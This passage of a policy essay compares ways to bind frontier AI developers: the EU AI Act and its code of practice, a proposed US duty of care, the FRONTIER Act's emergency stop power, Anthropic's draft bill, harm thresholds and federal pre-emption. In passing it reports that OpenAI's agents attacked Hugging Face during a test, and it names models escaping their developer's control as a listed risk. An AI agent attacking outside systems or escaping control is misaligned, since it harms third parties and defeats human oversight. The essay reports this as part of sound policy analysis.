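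ARI argues that a private industry of independent assessors doesn't exist yet and will take time to develop, so the government should carry out the checks first and gradually hand them over to assessors it has approved. That would avoid the conflict of interest, but it would require a larger public agency, which would have to compete with developers for staff.

### A code that counts as compliance

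The EU sets duties in law and supplements them with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks to the public, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act leaves many details open, such as how much evaluation is enough, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in many of them. A developer that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it is meeting the Act's duties, while one that doesn't sign must show this another way.

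When a statute backs a code of practice, the statute still binds companies that refuse to sign the code. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI when it appeared, but the AI Act still applies to it. The EU's disinformation code works in much the same way. Under the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, a company that didn't sign had no obligations.

The penalties are also much larger than in the American states. The European Commission can fine a developer up to €15m or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with turnover of $20bn, the maximum fine is $600m, nearly three times the $220m needed to deter the developer in the example. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so the fines have had little time to affect conduct.

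A code can also include commitments that the legislature was unwilling to require. CSIS notes that outside evaluation is controversial in Europe too and that the Act doesn't mandate it. Signatories to the code are generally expected to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. A company can refuse to sign, but it must then explain to the Commission why its own arrangements are good enough. Officials can also revise a code more easily than a statute, which helps when tests go out of date but also gives developers regular opportunities to lobby for weaker terms.

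### A duty of care

A duty of care legally requires a company to take reasonable precautions, whatever it has promised. In September 2026, American senators were discussing such a duty for AI developers. They considered letting the Secretary of Commerce ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

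A negligence suit applies a similar standard, but only after an accident, and the victim has to prove that the developer failed to meet it. Under the senators' proposal, even before any accident, an official could ask whether the developer met the standard, and the developer would have to supply the evidence. That would help with catastrophic harm, which a later payment can't make up for.

A duty of care is a vague standard, which is both its main advantage and its main drawback. Six weeks of testing might be wasteful for a small update and far too little for a model that can break into computer networks. A duty of care can require different amounts of testing for each without an amendment, and a developer can't satisfy it by training a model to pass one test. But developers wouldn't know in advance exactly what the law required. A cautious company might spend too much on documents to prove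 its care, while a bold one might take the risk that officials would challenge it.

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

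### A power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has got further, and was introduced on 23 July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its duties vary with the developer's size and include risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom describes the bill's public standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", which goes beyond following the developer's own plan.

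The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not after a release.

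Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The criticism is fair, because if the government can use its strongest power only at the last moment, an official who sees a developer neglecting its tests in March may have to wait until the model is dangerous in June to use it.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft suggests that it would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Those companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review them regularly. An evaluator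 that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This duty would help evaluators who fear losing their next contract, because clients could hardly object to a report that the law requires.

Under Anthropic's draft, only the Department of Commerce could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue the order directly. Requiring a judge's approval makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes, but a hearing takes time. Suppose a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance each day of causing a $100bn disaster. Each day of waiting then adds $100m in expected harm. If wrongly halting a harmless model costs $300m, a three-day hearing is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one wrongful halt for every rightful halt it delays. A statute could avoid much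 of the harm from delay by letting the secretary stop a model for a few days while a judge considered the case.

The government can already stop some releases without a safety statute. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, so the company has an obvious interest in that clause. But clear limits would also benefit other developers and customers who had built products on a model.

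### How large a risk has to be

The American laws mostly define catastrophic risk by the number of people harmed or the dollar value of the damage. SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. CSIS finds that current state laws and bills set thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1bn in damage. Anthropic's draft sets the threshold for the power to stop a model at 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1bn in damage, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

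These statutory figures are far lower than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. A model that could cause a $5bn disaster would be well above the statutory threshold but well below OpenAI's. In this respect, the states did more than copy the companies' promises.

But the numbers cover only the size of the loss, and its probability is described in words such as "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent". A 1% chance of losing $100bn has an expected cost of $1bn, and a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss has an expected cost of $100,000. Both risks involve a loss of more than $1bn, so officials and judges would have to decide which is foreseeable enough to count. Legislators who disagree about the probability of disaster can vote for the same text and leave a court to settle the question.

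The thresholds also leave out diffuse harm. If a chatbot's bad advice cost each of 50 million users $30, the total would be $1.5bn, but no single incident would account for it. The EU's broader definition includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and harm to the environment. European regulators can also designate smaller models that pose such risks. In the United States, a diffuse loss is more likely to come under consumer protection law.

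Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents AI labs have disclosed so far caused $1bn of damage or widespread deaths. Officials might still have been able to act, since these laws cover the risk of such harm as well as the harm itself. But a prosecutor would find it easier to prove that a company had misled people about its controls than that a break-in at one company could have led to a billion-dollar loss.

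### How pre-emption could turn a duty back into a promise

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid the states to legislate on a subject. This is called *pre-emption*. Suppose Congress barred the states from requiring audits of AI developers and required none itself. Illinois could no longer enforce its audit duty, which would become a voluntary commitment again. A developer might keep hiring an auditor because its customers liked it, but it could stop if a rival was about to release a model.

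The FRONTIER Act as introduced is less drastic because it would replace the state duties it removes with federal ones. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill includes federal duties in all three areas. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The public would gain where the federal duty was stricter than state law or applied to developers in states with no law, and lose where state law had been stricter.

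On 19 November Trahan proposed a different rule, under which federal law would be only a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but not those that protect the public more. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, while federal law required reports of all serious incidents within 15 days. Each rule is stricter in one respect, so a developer would probably ask a court to strike down the state's rule.

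A broader discussion draft that the same two representatives released in June would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, unless Congress extended the ban. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Such a ban would also remove the threat of state legislation, which gives developers one reason to keep their voluntary commitments.

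The industry argues for a single rulebook on the grounds that differing state laws cost money and protect nobody. Legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The association estimates that pre-emption of state laws would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035, but most of this is extra tax revenue that it expects, on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI. Its president, Matt Schruers, says inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most.

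The legislature should weigh the burden of duplicated paperwork, but this seems a weak argument for pre-empting state frontier safety laws. These laws apply mainly to a few very large companies, and CSIS finds that the laws impose similar main duties. The argument is stronger for broad laws on the use of AI, which can affect every employer or shop that uses a chatbot. ARI would allow pre-emption only for specific safety functions that a strong federal law had taken over, and would not let compliance with that law protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

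The administration has also pressured the states, without new legislation. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some of these laws by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

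Such pressure can work before any court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May while suits from the Justice Department and xAI were still pending. In Utah, Fiefia's bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

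### The position in December 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. At the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

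Democrats will have new majorities in Congress after winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But if President Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member voted, they would need at least 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate from outside the Democratic majorities.

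The states may act sooner. Fiefia's bill could return in Utah's next session, and New York can begin enforcing the RAISE Act on 1 January, before the new Congress meets.
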